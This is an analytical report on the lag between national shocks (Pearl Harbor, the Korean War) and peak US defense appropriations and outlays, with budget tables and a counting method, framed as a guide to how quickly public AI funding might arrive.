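# How long governments took to reach peak spending after Pearl Harbor, Korea, Sputnik and September 2001, and what that implies for AI

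## How to measure the time from a shock to peak spending

Governments often raise defense or technology spending steeply after a shock, which here means an event with a clear date, such as an invasion or a rival's technical success. The lag to peak is the time from the shock to the highest yearly spending in the surge that follows. The United States has had at least four such surges since 1940: after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the North Korean invasion of South Korea in June 1950, the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 and the attacks of September 2001. Their lags range from less than a year to most of a decade. They may help estimate whether public money for artificial intelligence (AI) would arrive in months or years if the returns to AI suddenly looked decisive for the economy or for war.

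The lag between a shock and peak spending matters most to people who expect AI to advance fast. Large AI systems need chips, data centers and electric power. A government could pay for more of these than private investors will, or for defenses against what the systems make possible. But if AI goes from useful to decisive in eighteen months, only money that agencies can spend in that time will matter. If the lag is five years, the government would have to rely on what it had already funded.

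### From request to payment

The president first requests money in a yearly budget. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Congress must then pass two defense bills each year, one on policy and one on spending. Only the spending bill becomes an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit public money.

Even without a shock, Congress can take months to pass a defense budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee sent the full Senate an $852.4 billion bill for fiscal year (FY) 2026 on 31 July 2025 (*Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2026*, 2025), but the fiscal year began on 1 October with no defense appropriation in place. The appropriation became law on 3 February 2026, four months late, although the Department of Defense's *Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026) lists it as effective from the previous 1 October. For FY2025, Congress never agreed on a new budget and held most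 spending at 2024 levels.

An appropriation gives an agency budget authority, the total it may newly commit in a year. The agency uses that authority to take on obligations, which are binding commitments to pay, by signing contracts, placing orders or hiring people. An outlay occurs when the government pays. The Congressional Research Service warns in *FY2005 Defense Budget* (2004) that people often confuse budget authority with outlays, and says that "defense spending" strictly means outlays.

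The gap between authority and payment can be long by design. Under the Pentagon's "full funding" policy for weapons and buildings, Congress approves the whole cost of a batch of ships or aircraft in one year, though the yard or factory may need several years to deliver them. The last payments on an aircraft carrier may come a decade after Congress granted the authority, according to the Department of Defense's *National Defense Budget Estimates for FY 2025* (2024), known as the Green Book.

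In an emergency, Congress can act faster by passing a supplemental appropriation, which is extra money outside the regular yearly budget. If the president agrees, it can exempt that money from the legal limits on annual spending. Supplementals make a peak hard to recognize while it is happening. In July 2004, the Congressional Research Service's figures showed the Pentagon's budget authority falling from $441.7 billion in FY2004 to $427.6 billion in FY2005, but the FY2005 figure was still a request and another supplemental was still to come. The final accounts in the Green Book show a rise from $471.0 billion to $483.9 billion, and the budget kept growing for years.

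Reconciliation lets a budget bill pass the Senate by simple majority, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Defense money that Congress grants this way counts as mandatory, meaning that the authority to spend it comes from standing law rather than the yearly appropriations acts. The easier vote does not guarantee that the money will be used quickly. Congress put defense money into a reconciliation act in July 2025, but the White House's Office of Management and Budget did not release its allotment of that money until February 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *DoD's 2026 Budget Request and Plan for Funding* (2026). Until then, outsiders could not tell how much would go to each Pentagon account.

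### The fiscal calendar

Yearly totals follow the government's fiscal year, which is named after the calendar year in which it ends. The American fiscal year began on 1 July until 1976 and has begun on 1 October since then, so FY1952 ended on 30 June 1952 and FY2002 ended on 30 September 2002. Applying today's calendar to the Korean War would make each lag three months too long. The change also created a "transition quarter", July to September 1976, which belongs to neither FY1976 nor FY1977 and has no column in the Green Book's historical tables. None of the four surges crosses that quarter, but counting fiscal years across it would make a lag three months too short.

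Subtracting one fiscal year from another produces larger errors. North Korea invaded South Korea five days before the end of FY1950, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik three months into FY1958. In both cases, subtraction would give a lag of one year if spending peaked in the next fiscal year, but that year ended about twelve months after the invasion and almost twenty-one months after Sputnik.

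### What counts as the peak

A surge can have several peaks, depending on whether one measures budget authority or outlays, and whether in current or constant dollars. Current dollars use the prices of the time. To remove inflation and get constant dollars, the analyst divides the current figure by a deflator, a price index that equals 100 in a chosen base year, and multiplies by 100. In the Green Book's example for FY2005, budget authority was $483.9 billion and the deflator was 62.02, which gives $780.2 billion at FY2025 prices.

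The peak year can depend on which measure of spending is used. For example, the same set of accounts gives four different peak years between FY1981 and FY1991 for the military build-up under President Reagan, which is not one of the four cases.

| Measure (Department of Defense only) | Peak year | Amount in that year |
|---|---|---|
| Budget authority, constant FY2025 dollars | FY1985 | $798.8 billion |
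| Outlays, constant FY2025 dollars | FY1987 | $739.4 billion |
| Outlays, current dollars | FY1989 | $294.9 billion |
| Budget authority, current dollars | FY1990 | $293.0 billion |

The FY1990 peak is mostly an effect of inflation. Budget authority that year was 2 percent above FY1985 in current dollars but about 12 percent below it in constant dollars. Constant-dollar outlays peaked in FY1987, but FY1989 came within 0.2 percent of that peak. After September 2001, budget authority peaked in FY2010 in current dollars and in FY2008 in constant dollars.

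Some historians and economists prefer to measure defense spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, which can change the date of the peak again. If spending grows by 3 percent while the economy grows by 5 percent, the share falls. GDP share is a sensible measure of the burden a country accepted, but it is a weaker guide to how fast a government can increase spending, because a recession raises the share even if spending stays flat.

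The choice of which spending to count also matters. "National defense" in the federal accounts covers more than the Department of Defense, and includes nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy, for which Congress appropriated $16.75 billion in FY2004. Besides budget authority and outlays, the Green Book has a third series, total obligational authority. When Congress cancels money it granted in an earlier year, total obligational authority falls in the year of the grant, while budget authority falls in the year of the cancellation. Budget authority is therefore closer to what Congress decided in a given year, so it is the better series for timing a political response.

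### The counting rule

Comparing surges sixty years apart requires the same start and end points for each. The count starts on the date of the shock. For appropriations, it stops on the day the president signed the law if a single law carried the decisive sum, and otherwise on the last day of the fiscal year with the highest total. For outlays, it always stops on the last day of the peak fiscal year, because the government makes payments throughout the year and no single date marks the peak. The appropriations lag, which comes first, measures how fast a government decided to spend, and the outlay lag measures how fast it then paid. If spending peaks in different years in current and constant dollars, the answer should include both years.

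Measuring to the last day of the peak fiscal year overstates the lag, because most of that year's money has already been spent by then, some of it eleven months earlier. This bias is the same for every lag that ends with a fiscal year, so it distorts the absolute numbers more than the comparison between cases. Signing dates don't have this bias, so a lag that ends with a signature will look somewhat shorter than one that ends with a fiscal year.

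The lag is harder to measure when there is a later trigger, meaning an event or decision that raised spending again after the first shock. President Kennedy's 1961 decision to send astronauts to the Moon did this for the space budget. The lag from Sputnik to the peak of that budget includes more than three years before that decision. Counting from 1961 excludes those years, but also excludes the shock that started the surge. No rule settles which starting point is right, so a case with a later trigger needs both lags.

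The Green Book's tables of Pentagon budget authority and outlays begin in FY1948, so they cover Korea and everything since. Figures for Pearl Harbor and the civilian space program have to come from other sources.

### Why payments peak after appropriations

The Green Book also contains outlay rates. For each Pentagon account, these give the share of an appropriation that the department expects to pay out in each of the first ten years. Researchers can use these rates to estimate how much cash the department would pay out each year after a surge in appropriations.

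Suppose Congress votes $100 billion in a single year: $30 billion for pay, $30 billion for operations, $30 billion for aircraft and $10 billion for ships. The split is invented, but the rates are the department's own. It assumes that pay goes out entirely in the first year. For the rest, the example uses the rates for Army operation and maintenance, Air Force aircraft procurement and Navy shipbuilding. Payments in any year are the sum, over the four accounts, of the amount voted times that year's rate. In the second year, for instance, operations pay out 47.88 percent, aircraft 24 percent and ships 22 percent:

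30 × 0.4788 + 30 × 0.24 + 10 × 0.22 = 14.4 + 7.2 + 2.2 = $23.8 billion

| Billions of dollars | Voted | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operations | 30.0 | 10.4 | 14.4 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Aircraft | 30.0 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Ships | 10.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Total | 100.0 | 43.8 | 23.8 | 15.0 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

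(Rounding makes some rows and columns differ slightly from their totals.)

Less than half of the money goes out in the year of the vote, and almost $9 billion is still unpaid after four years. The example slightly overstates how quickly pay goes out. For FY2006, the Congressional Budget Office expected 97.5 percent of the Army's personnel money to go out in the first year, and the Office of Management and Budget expected 94.9 percent. Using the lower figure would move about $1.5 billion of the example's spending into later years. The signing date could matter more, because a supplemental that becomes law in mid-August leaves only about six weeks of the fiscal year, which would presumably shrink the first-year share. Spending could also be faster than in the example, which uses peacetime expectations from 2024, because factories on a war footing might deliver and be paid sooner.

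First-year outlays are so large because of pay. Without it, a $100 billion appropriation, with $40 billion for operations, $40 billion for aircraft and $20 billion for ships, would produce outlays of $18.6 billion in the first year, $33.2 billion in the second, $21.5 billion in the third and $12.9 billion in the fourth. Outlays would then peak a year after the appropriation, even if every contractor stayed on schedule.

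The outlay lag therefore depends a good deal on what the money is spent on. The department expects to pay out 85 percent of Air Force research money within two years, but only 20 percent of Army construction money in that time and 63 percent within four years. In a public surge for AI, money for research contracts and rented computing would probably be paid out about as fast as the Air Force research money, and money for new government data centers at a pace closer to that of Army construction.

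Most surges also last longer than a year, so payments from one year's appropriation overlap with payments from the next. If Congress appropriates $50 billion, $100 billion, $80 billion and $50 billion in four successive years, using the original mix that includes pay, outlays come to $21.9 billion, $55.7 billion, $66.3 billion and $60.3 billion. Even with no delays, appropriations peak in the second year and outlays in the third, because in the third year the government is still paying out $23.8 billion from the second year's appropriation and $7.5 billion from the first year's. The Pentagon's accounts for the Korean War have the same one-year gap, with budget authority peaking in FY1952 and outlays in FY1953.

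## Pearl Harbor and the war budgets of 1940 to 1945

Congress had been voting large sums for defense for eighteen months when Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. Measuring the time to peak spending only from the attack would leave out the start of the buildup, so this case needs a second starting point, June 1940, when France fell to Germany.

### The buildup before the attack

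In January 1940, during a lull in the European war, President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for $1.8 billion for national defense, according to *Defensive Measures of the United States 1940*. The House Appropriations Committee cut about a tenth of what it was asked for. It allowed 57 new airplanes instead of 496 and removed about $12 million for an air base in Alaska. The full House approved the cuts. By the time the Senate took up the bill, German armies were moving west. On 16 May Roosevelt asked Congress for more money and for 50,000 planes.

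The Army Chief of Staff's *Biennial Reports* also date the change to May 1940. Before then, Congress cut the War Department's requests even though public interest in defense was growing. The following fiscal year brought "the ready appropriation of billions of dollars".

In July, TIME reported that Congress had finished work on a bill for a "two-ocean" Navy. The bill raised the Navy's authorized tonnage by 70 percent, to be reached by 1946 at an estimated cost of $4 billion, but it did not fund the ships. At about the same time, Roosevelt asked for another $4.85 billion for defense, nearly three times what the government had spent on it in all of FY1940.

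The Lend-Lease Act of March 1941 let the president send arms to countries fighting Germany, and Congress then appropriated an initial $7 billion. Taylor (1941), in *Defense Aid Supplemental Appropriation Bill, 1941*, presented the House Appropriations Committee's case for voting the whole sum at once, which was that with only part of the money, officials would have to delay some weapons orders until another vote. In August, the *First Supplemental National Defense Appropriation Act, 1942* (1941) provided more money for the American forces, including $443 million for Army clothing and equipment.

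These laws raised appropriations much faster than payments. The War Department, which then ran the Army and its air forces, received $16.9 billion in appropriations for FY1941, about ten times what all of national defense had cost the year before. It paid out only $3.9 billion during FY1941.

### Defense outlays, FY1940 to FY1946

The dollar figures below come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Federal Government—Outlays and Debt* (2003). The economic shares come from an older edition of the Green Book, the Department of Defense's *National Defense Budget Estimates for FY 2014* (2013), whose table goes back to FY1940. Fiscal years in this period ended on 30 June.

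| Fiscal year | National defense outlays (billions of dollars) | Share of GDP | Share of federal outlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1.7 | 1.7% | 17.5% |
| 1941 | 6.4 | 5.6% | 47.1% |
| 1942 | 25.7 | 17.8% | 73.0% |
| 1943 | 66.7 | 37.0% | 84.9% |
| 1944 | 79.1 | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| 1945 | 83.0 | 37.5% | 89.5% |
| 1946 | 42.7 | 19.2% | 77.3% |

Outlays peaked in FY1945 in dollars and in FY1944 as a share of GDP. The dollar peak is still FY1945 after correcting for inflation, because outlays rose by 4.8 percent between those two years and prices rose by less.

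Spending was close to both peaks long before it reached them. Defense took 37.0 percent of GDP in FY1943, within a percentage point of its highest share ever, and that year ended less than nineteen months after Pearl Harbor. When Roosevelt revised the budget for FY1944, TIME judged that the rate of war spending had "reached top speed", though it expected the totals to keep rising. The revised budget put war spending at $97 billion for the year, but federal outlays for all purposes came to $91.3 billion.

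### What Congress voted after the attack

Congress passed its first wartime appropriation within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor, but the bill predated the attack. Voteview's *77th Congress > House > Vote 76*, an entry in a database of congressional votes, records that the House passed a defense supplemental by 310 to 5 on 5 December 1941, two days before the attack. On 12 December the Senate passed a supplemental of $10.57 billion, apparently the same bill. A United Press dispatch in The Harvard Crimson, *U. S. Has Midway, Wake; Guam, Luzon Repel Japs* (1941), called it "America's first wartime money bill". Roosevelt signed it on 17 December.

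*Initial Federal Budget Response to the 1941 Attack on Pearl Harbor* (Keith 2001), a Congressional Research Service report, describes this law as a relatively modest sum that the administration had requested earlier, and so not a response to the attack. The timing supports the view that it was not a response, although the Senate may have enlarged the bill after 7 December. The sum was modest only compared with what came next, since the Senate's version was larger than all defense outlays in FY1941.

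Keith considers the budget that Roosevelt sent to Congress on 5 January 1942 the first major budgetary response to Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt requested $13.6 billion in war appropriations for FY1943 and warned that large supplemental requests would follow. He gave only totals, saying that war plans were secret.

| Date | Law | Known amounts |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1941 | Third defense supplemental for FY1942 | $10.6 billion in the Senate's version |
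| 23 December 1941 | Supplemental for non-military needs related to defense | Small |
| 30 January 1942 | Fourth defense supplemental for FY1942 | Included $1.5 billion for Army ordnance and $9.0 billion for the Air Corps |
| 7 February 1942 | Regular Navy appropriation for FY1943 | Included $4.0 billion for building ships and $2.9 billion for naval ordnance |
| Early 1942 | Further war supplemental | $32.8 billion in the House's version, of which about $23.5 billion was for the War Department |
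| Early July 1942 | Regular Army appropriation for FY1943 | About $43 billion in the House's version |

The House passed the Army bill by 352 to 0, and TIME called it the largest appropriation on record in any country. It became law as *An Act Making appropriations for the Military Establishment* (1942). The *First Supplemental National Defense Appropriation Act, 1943* (1942) followed later in July. A further bill, which TIME also reported, brought the Navy's available funds for FY1943 to almost $31 billion, including authority to sign contracts before money was appropriated.

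Congress appropriated almost $100 billion in the six months after the attack and another $60 billion in the next four months, according to the Bureau of the Budget's 1946 history of the war administration (in the part on 1942, *Defensive War*). The Army received $95 billion of the total and the Navy $50 billion.

Congress kept its ordinary budget procedures during the war. As Keith points out, Roosevelt neither sought nor received a "blank check", and Congress went on voting specific sums for named accounts. The Navy's act for FY1943 included $2,000 for the Naval War College alongside the billions for ships. The First War Powers Act of December 1941 let the president move functions between agencies, but an agency that took over a function still had to spend the money appropriated for it on the original purpose.

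The appropriation accounts became much broader. In peacetime, a procurement officer who placed orders before Congress had appropriated the money could be committing a crime. After the declaration of war, according to *Defensive War*, Congress appropriated lump sums so large that funding no longer constrained the military agencies. The agencies placed more than $100 billion of contracts in the first half of 1942, more than industry could produce any time soon. The War Department's books show only $33 billion of obligations in those months, so the larger figure probably includes preliminary orders and orders from the Navy and other agencies.

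### When each stage peaked

The Army's supply organization, the Army Service Forces, followed the War Department's money from appropriation to payment in its *Statistical Review*. Adding up its quarterly figures gives these yearly totals:

| Fiscal year | Funds authorized | Obligations | Expenditures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 16.9 | 13.8 | 3.9 |
| 1942 | 75.6 | 45.1 | 15.9 |
| 1943 | 44.8 | 62.1 | 45.6 |
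| 1944 | 62.2 | 43.2 | 51.9 |
| 1945 | 20.1 | 43.1 | 54.7 |

(War Department military funds, in billions of dollars.)

Appropriations peaked in FY1942, obligations in FY1943 and expenditures in FY1945. At the end of 1941 the department owed $15.3 billion on orders it had placed but not yet paid for. By September 1943 it owed $55.7 billion.

FY1942 was probably also the peak year for appropriations to all the services together. In FY1943 the Army received $44.8 billion and the Navy $31 billion, for a total of about $76 billion, no more than the War Department alone had received the year before. Running totals for the whole defense program since June 1940 are consistent with this. Roosevelt put the program at $75 billion at the start of January 1942. By the middle of that year, TIME put it at $205 billion, including an Army bill that the House had just passed. *America's Huge Budget*, a newspaper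 report of January 1944, gave a total of $344 billion as of December 1943. The program therefore grew by about $130 billion in six months and by about $139 billion in the next eighteen. The compilers of these totals did not all treat contract authority the same way, but that can't explain such a large difference in pace.

The same newspaper report gives appropriations of $115 billion for FY1944, which seems to point to a later peak, but that figure probably includes reappropriations, unused money from earlier grants that Congress voted on again. Reappropriations made up $38 billion of the $108 billion the report gives for FY1945. *Statistical Review* confirms that the War Department relied heavily on reappropriations late in the war and that its new appropriations never again reached the FY1942 level.

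No single law provided the decisive sum, so the appropriations lag ends on 30 June 1942, the last day of the fiscal year. Using the date of the largest law, the Army act of early July, would change the lag by only a few days. The second column of the table below counts from 22 June 1940, when France signed its armistice with Germany.

| End of the count | From the fall of France | From Pearl Harbor |
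|---|---|---|
| Peak appropriations (30 June 1942) | 24 months | 7 months |
| Peak outlays as a share of GDP (30 June 1944) | 48 months | 31 months |
| Peak outlays in dollars (30 June 1945) | 60 months | 43 months |

The 43-month lag is a poor measure of how fast the government was able to spend. War Department expenditures had already reached $11.6 billion in the last quarter of 1942, 78 percent of the level in the war's highest quarter, April to June 1945. Germany surrendered in the middle of that quarter, and expenditures fell from about $4.9 billion a month in that quarter to about $4.1 billion in July. If Germany had held out into the autumn, the dollar peak might well have come later. The nineteen months from Pearl Harbor to the end of FY1943, or the three years from the fall of France, are a better measure of how fast spending rose.

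### Whether the attack caused the surge

Outlays were already rising steeply before the attack. They almost quadrupled in FY1941, a year of peace, and quadrupled again in FY1942, which began a little over five months before Pearl Harbor. War Department expenditures averaged about $330 million a month in FY1941 and about $775 million a month from July to December 1941. *Defensive War* estimates that about 15 percent of US industrial production was already going to military uses when the country entered the war.

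Earlier decisions also contributed a good deal to the payments of early 1942. The War Department paid out $11.3 billion from January to June. On 31 December 1941 it had owed $15.3 billion on orders, most of them placed before the attack. Some of the $11.3 billion went to soldiers' pay and other new running costs, but the amount owed on those orders was large enough to cover the whole increase in spending from the second half of 1941.

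The money Congress had voted by then could not have paid for the rest of the war. At the start of January 1942 the entire program, including the December supplemental, was $75 billion, less than the outlays of FY1944 alone. It had grown by $45 billion over 1941, or less than $4 billion a month, and it grew by almost $22 billion a month in the first half of 1942.

Congress might have reached the same totals more slowly without an attack, since the program was growing each year and the war in Europe was going badly. But the politics of 1941 make growth on that scale hard to assume. Only a few months before Pearl Harbor, according to *Defensive War*, Congress had slowed the building of training camps. The surge that began in 1940 explains the rise in outlays until about the middle of 1942. The attack and Germany's declaration of war four days later explain most of how high spending went after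 that. Pearl Harbor therefore did more than speed up the buildup, but the earlier preparation made so fast a response possible.

Because of that preparation, June 1940 is a fairer starting date for outlays, and Pearl Harbor is best treated as a later trigger. The seven months from Pearl Harbor to peak appropriations are a fair measure of how fast Congress could act once nearly everyone agreed on the need, but a poor one of how fast a government could build up from little. By December 1941 the services already had contracts, plants under construction and staff who knew how to place orders.

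Much of the early money went into buildings and plants that had to be finished before they could produce weapons. In a budget message in early 1945, Roosevelt counted $28 billion spent since July 1940 on munitions factories, camps, depots, hospitals, war housing and similar facilities, roughly an eighth of all defense outlays up to then.

### The Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb program is the closest wartime parallel to a surge in spending on one technology, and people who want a large public AI program often ask for an "AI Manhattan Project". The scientific case for the bomb predated Pearl Harbor. Some scientists warned from 1939 that Germany might be building one. In October 1941 Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, told Roosevelt of a British finding that a uranium bomb was feasible, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reached a similar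 conclusion in November.

Roosevelt gave secret, tentative approval to the atomic bomb project in January 1942 and final approval to build a bomb that December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The Army Corps of Engineers took charge between the two approvals. Nobody knew which way of making the bomb's fuel would work, so the project paid for both enriching uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and producing plutonium at Hanford, Washington.

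The first estimate of the project's cost was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The project actually cost about $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, about fifteen times as much. The two extra years explain only part of the gap, because spending in the peak year alone was about six times the original three-year estimate.

The Congressional Research Service names 1946 as that peak year, but this doesn't fit its own figures. It puts the project's peak-year spending at 1.0 percent of federal outlays and 0.4 percent of GDP. The second share should equal the first multiplied by total federal outlays as a share of GDP, which were 24.8 percent in FY1946 and 43.7 percent in FY1944:

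FY1946: 1.0% × 0.248 = 0.25% of GDP

FY1944: 1.0% × 0.437 = 0.44% of GDP

The results for FY1943, FY1944 and FY1945 all round to 0.4 percent, with FY1945 at 0.42 percent. FY1944 is the most likely peak, because the Manhattan Project did much of its costliest construction at Oak Ridge and Hanford in 1943 and 1944, and Roosevelt gave final approval only halfway through FY1943. The Congressional Research Service took its project figures from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, and "1946" is most likely a slip in the note that names the peak years.

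One percent of federal outlays in FY1944 or FY1945 was a little over $0.9 billion. That leaves about $1.3 billion for the project's other four years, or an average of $0.3 billion a year.

Congress appropriated this money without knowing what it was for. When members asked about the project, the Secretary of War discouraged them from pressing their questions or visiting its sites. According to General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, congressional leaders gave War Department officials what amounted to a blank check in February 1944, even though the leaders "remained completely in the dark" about the work. The project was an exception to Keith's finding that Roosevelt received no blank check for the war as a whole. The secrecy was easier to keep because the project was small relative to the war budget. Even in its peak year it took little more than 1 percent of defense outlays, and Congress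 was by then voting billions of dollars at a time for single Army accounts.

The secrecy also means that no public vote marks when Congress decided to pay for the bomb, so the project has no comparable appropriations lag. If spending peaked in FY1944, the outlay lag was 31 months from Pearl Harbor, about two and a half years from Roosevelt's tentative approval and about a year and a half from his final approval. A peak in FY1945 would add twelve months to each.

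## The invasion of South Korea and the defense budgets of 1950 to 1953

Five months before North Korea invaded the South, President Harry Truman was still trying to cut the defense budget. In January 1950 he asked Congress for $13.1 billion for FY1951, including $12.3 billion for the armed services, down from the $14.0 billion Congress had authorized for them the year before. On 1 March, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson gave the services a provisional ceiling of $12.2 billion for FY1952, according to *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, an official history (Poole, 1998). Truman told reporters on 4 May that the next defense budget would be smaller and that "we are not alarmed in any sense of the word".

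### The Soviet atomic test and NSC-68

Truman held to these cuts even though the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than American officials expected. In response, he ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in January 1950 and asked the State and Defense departments to review American strategy. But the test had little effect on the defense budget in the ten months before the invasion. The administration requested only one increase, $350 million in April, mostly for aircraft, which was less than 3 percent of the total. Congress wanted somewhat more, and by June a Senate subcommittee was recommending nearly $15.6 billion.

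The strategy review produced a paper known as NSC-68, which reached Truman on 7 April 1950. Its drafters, led by Paul Nitze of the State Department, warned that the Soviet Union could have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954 and urged a rapid military buildup. Nitze hoped that Truman would declassify the paper to win public support for higher spending, according to the "NSC-68" chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

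The paper contained no cost estimates, although the drafters had informally agreed that the military budget should rise to $35 billion or even $50 billion a year. Truman refused to approve the paper without knowing the cost and sent it to the National Security Council for an estimate. The Budget Bureau objected that it overemphasized the military side of the Cold War and overlooked American advantages in air, naval and nuclear strength.

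Secretary of State Dean Acheson later doubted that a large expansion would have happened without the invasion. The budgets of early 1950 support that view, but officials weren't due to finish the cost estimates until August, so nobody can know what Truman would have decided.

### The supplementals of FY1951

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, and by the end of the month Truman had committed American ground, sea and air forces. He then sent Congress four requests for extra FY1951 military funding.

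| Request | Billions of dollars | Main purposes | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 1950 | 10.5 | Larger forces; $3.3 billion for aircraft and $2.6 billion for armor, artillery, electronics and other major equipment | 27 September 1950 |
| 4 August 1950 | 1.2 | Mostly faster production of naval aircraft | 27 September 1950 |
| 1 December 1950 | 16.8 | First step in a planned four-year expansion; $9.2 billion for the Army | 6 January 1951 |
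| 5 April 1951 | 6.5 | Faster expansion after China entered the war | Apparently 31 May 1951 |

The July request followed three increases in the planned size of the forces. By 18 July the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had raised the goal for FY1951 from 1.5 million people to 2.1 million. Congress combined the July and August requests in the *Supplemental Appropriation Act, 1951* (1950), which became law three months after the invasion. Truman also obtained an extra $4 billion in military aid for allies, including $3.5 billion for Western Europe.

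Congress took five weeks to pass the December request as the *Second Supplemental Appropriation Act, 1951* (1951). FY1951 military appropriations then stood at $43.0 billion, more than three times Truman's original request, a little over six months after the invasion. Congress granted $6.4 billion of the $6.5 billion requested in April, apparently through *H. R. 8842, act making supplemental appropriations, fiscal year 1951* (1951).

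### The Chinese intervention

Officials had prepared the December request before China's armies attacked in force in late November and began driving United Nations troops out of North Korea, so it was not a response to that attack. When they prepared it, they expected to win the war soon and were even planning to slow the buildup. On 19 November the Joint Chiefs lowered their manpower goal for FY1952 from 3.3 million to 2.8 million.

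The Chinese attack probably helped the request through Congress. Representative George Mahon asked why the administration wasn't seeking more. George Marshall, who had replaced Johnson as Defense Secretary in September, answered that this was "about as fast as you can efficiently digest these sums of money".

China's entry had a clearer effect on the budgets that followed. On 14 December Truman approved NSC-68/4, a revised plan that moved the force goals for 1954 up to June 1952. The next day he proclaimed a national emergency. The Wilson Center's *Korea and the Fear of World War III* describes officials working intensely in early 1951, under the threat of global war, to turn this plan into budgets. Their work led to the April supplemental and to an FY1952 request for $55.7 billion for the services and $4.5 billion for military construction. Congress voted $56.9 billion in October 1951, and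 a construction act in November raised the total to $61.4 billion.

A projection from September 1950 gives a rough idea of how much the intervention changed. The National Security Council's staff then expected the armed forces to take on obligations of $54.0 billion in FY1951, $44.5 billion in each of the next two years and $43.3 billion in FY1954. Congress granted less budget authority than this in FY1951 and much more in FY1952, so the peak came a year later than projected. But over the four years, budget authority totaled $190.6 billion, only 2 percent more than the projected $186.3 billion.

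The two totals aren't strictly comparable, because one counts obligations and prices rose after 1950. Still, they suggest that China's entry did not make the program much larger than officials had projected in September. It probably prevented the cuts they were planning in November and led them to try to complete the program sooner.

### When appropriations and outlays peaked

The table below gives the Department of Defense's figures. Its last two columns cover weapons, research and construction together.

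| Fiscal year | Budget authority | Outlays | Weapons, research and construction: voted | Weapons, research and construction: paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 14.1 | 11.7 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 1951 | 47.5 | 19.6 | 25.6 | 4.8 |
| 1952 | 60.2 | 38.7 | 34.4 | 13.8 |
| 1953 | 48.6 | 43.4 | 24.3 | 19.5 |
| 1954 | 34.3 | 40.1 | 11.4 | 18.2 |

(Department of Defense only, in billions of current dollars.)

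Budget authority peaked in FY1952 and outlays in FY1953, in both current and constant dollars. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the FY1951 defense budget at $58 billion, which probably includes programs outside the Pentagon's accounts, such as that year's $5.2 billion in military aid.

The appropriations lag ends on 18 October 1951, when Truman signed the regular defense appropriation for FY1952, which provided most of that year's money. The table also gives the lag to the end of FY1952, for comparison with Pearl Harbor. Lags in the second column start from the later trigger, the main Chinese attack, which Poole dates to 28 November 1950.

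| End of the count | From the invasion | From the Chinese attack |
|---|---|---|
| Largest appropriation signed (18 October 1951) | 16 months | 11 months |
| End of peak year for budget authority (30 June 1952) | 24 months | 19 months |
| End of peak year for outlays (30 June 1953) | 36 months | 31 months |

Even the 16-month lag understates how quickly Congress acted. Budget authority for FY1951 was 79 percent of the FY1952 peak, and Congress had provided nearly all of it within a year of the invasion.

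### From votes to weapons

Most of the delay was in the money for weapons, research and construction. In FY1951 and FY1952 Congress voted $59.9 billion for these purposes, but the Pentagon paid out $18.5 billion, or 31 percent as much. By June 1953, a month before the armistice, Congress had voted $84.2 billion in total and the Pentagon had paid out $38.0 billion, less than half as much. Some of the payments were for orders placed before the war, so the share of the wartime money paid out was slightly lower than these figures suggest.

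Much of this delay was normal for the equipment. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, said fighters took 21 to 24 months to produce and heavy bombers 30 to 36 months. A fighter ordered as soon as Truman signed the first supplemental would have arrived in the summer of 1952, and a heavy bomber in 1953.

Production also fell behind schedule. In an August 1951 review, the National Security Council blamed shortages of machine tools, design and engineering problems, and poor distribution of scarce materials. It expected the Air Force to reach its goal of 95 wings (its main combat units) by mid-1952, but not to receive many of the wings' modern aircraft until 1953. That autumn the director of defense mobilization, Charles E. Wilson, predicted that spending would not peak until July 1953, which was nearly right.

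These delays help explain why appropriations fell after FY1952. At the end of 1951 the services still had not committed $38 billion of the previous two years' appropriations to contracts or other uses. Truce talks had begun in July, and the federal deficit was growing. In late December, Truman decided to stretch the buildup over more years. The services had first proposed a total of $71 billion for FY1953. Truman requested $52.4 billion, and Congress voted $46.6 billion in the main appropriation.

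The House also tried to limit military outlays in FY1953 to $46 billion. Robert Lovett, who had succeeded Marshall as Defense Secretary, warned that this would deprive the services of 3,000 aircraft. Congress dropped the limit, but the Pentagon spent only $43.4 billion. By then, the pace of production was limiting spending more than Congress was.

### How much of the money was for Korea

Much of the surge paid for forces intended to deter or fight the Soviet Union elsewhere, especially in Europe. The Pentagon did not keep separate accounts for the war, but the Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (2010) estimates that it cost about $30 billion. In the peak year, 1952, the war cost 4.2 percent of GDP, while all defense spending came to 13.2 percent.

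To obtain the estimate, the Congressional Research Service compared wartime outlays with a trend line from the average of the three years before the war to the average of the three years after it. Those averages were $11.0 billion and $36.9 billion. If the line runs from the middle of the earlier period, FY1949, to the middle of the later one, FY1955, it rises by $4.3 billion a year. Subtracting it from actual outlays gives the cost of the war in each year:

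FY1951: 19.6 − 19.6 = $0

FY1952: 38.7 − 23.9 = $14.8 billion

FY1953: 43.4 − 28.3 = $15.1 billion

The war cost $29.9 billion over those three years. Total outlays in the same period were $66.7 billion higher than they would have been at the FY1950 level, so the war accounts for about 45 percent of the increase and general rearmament for the rest.

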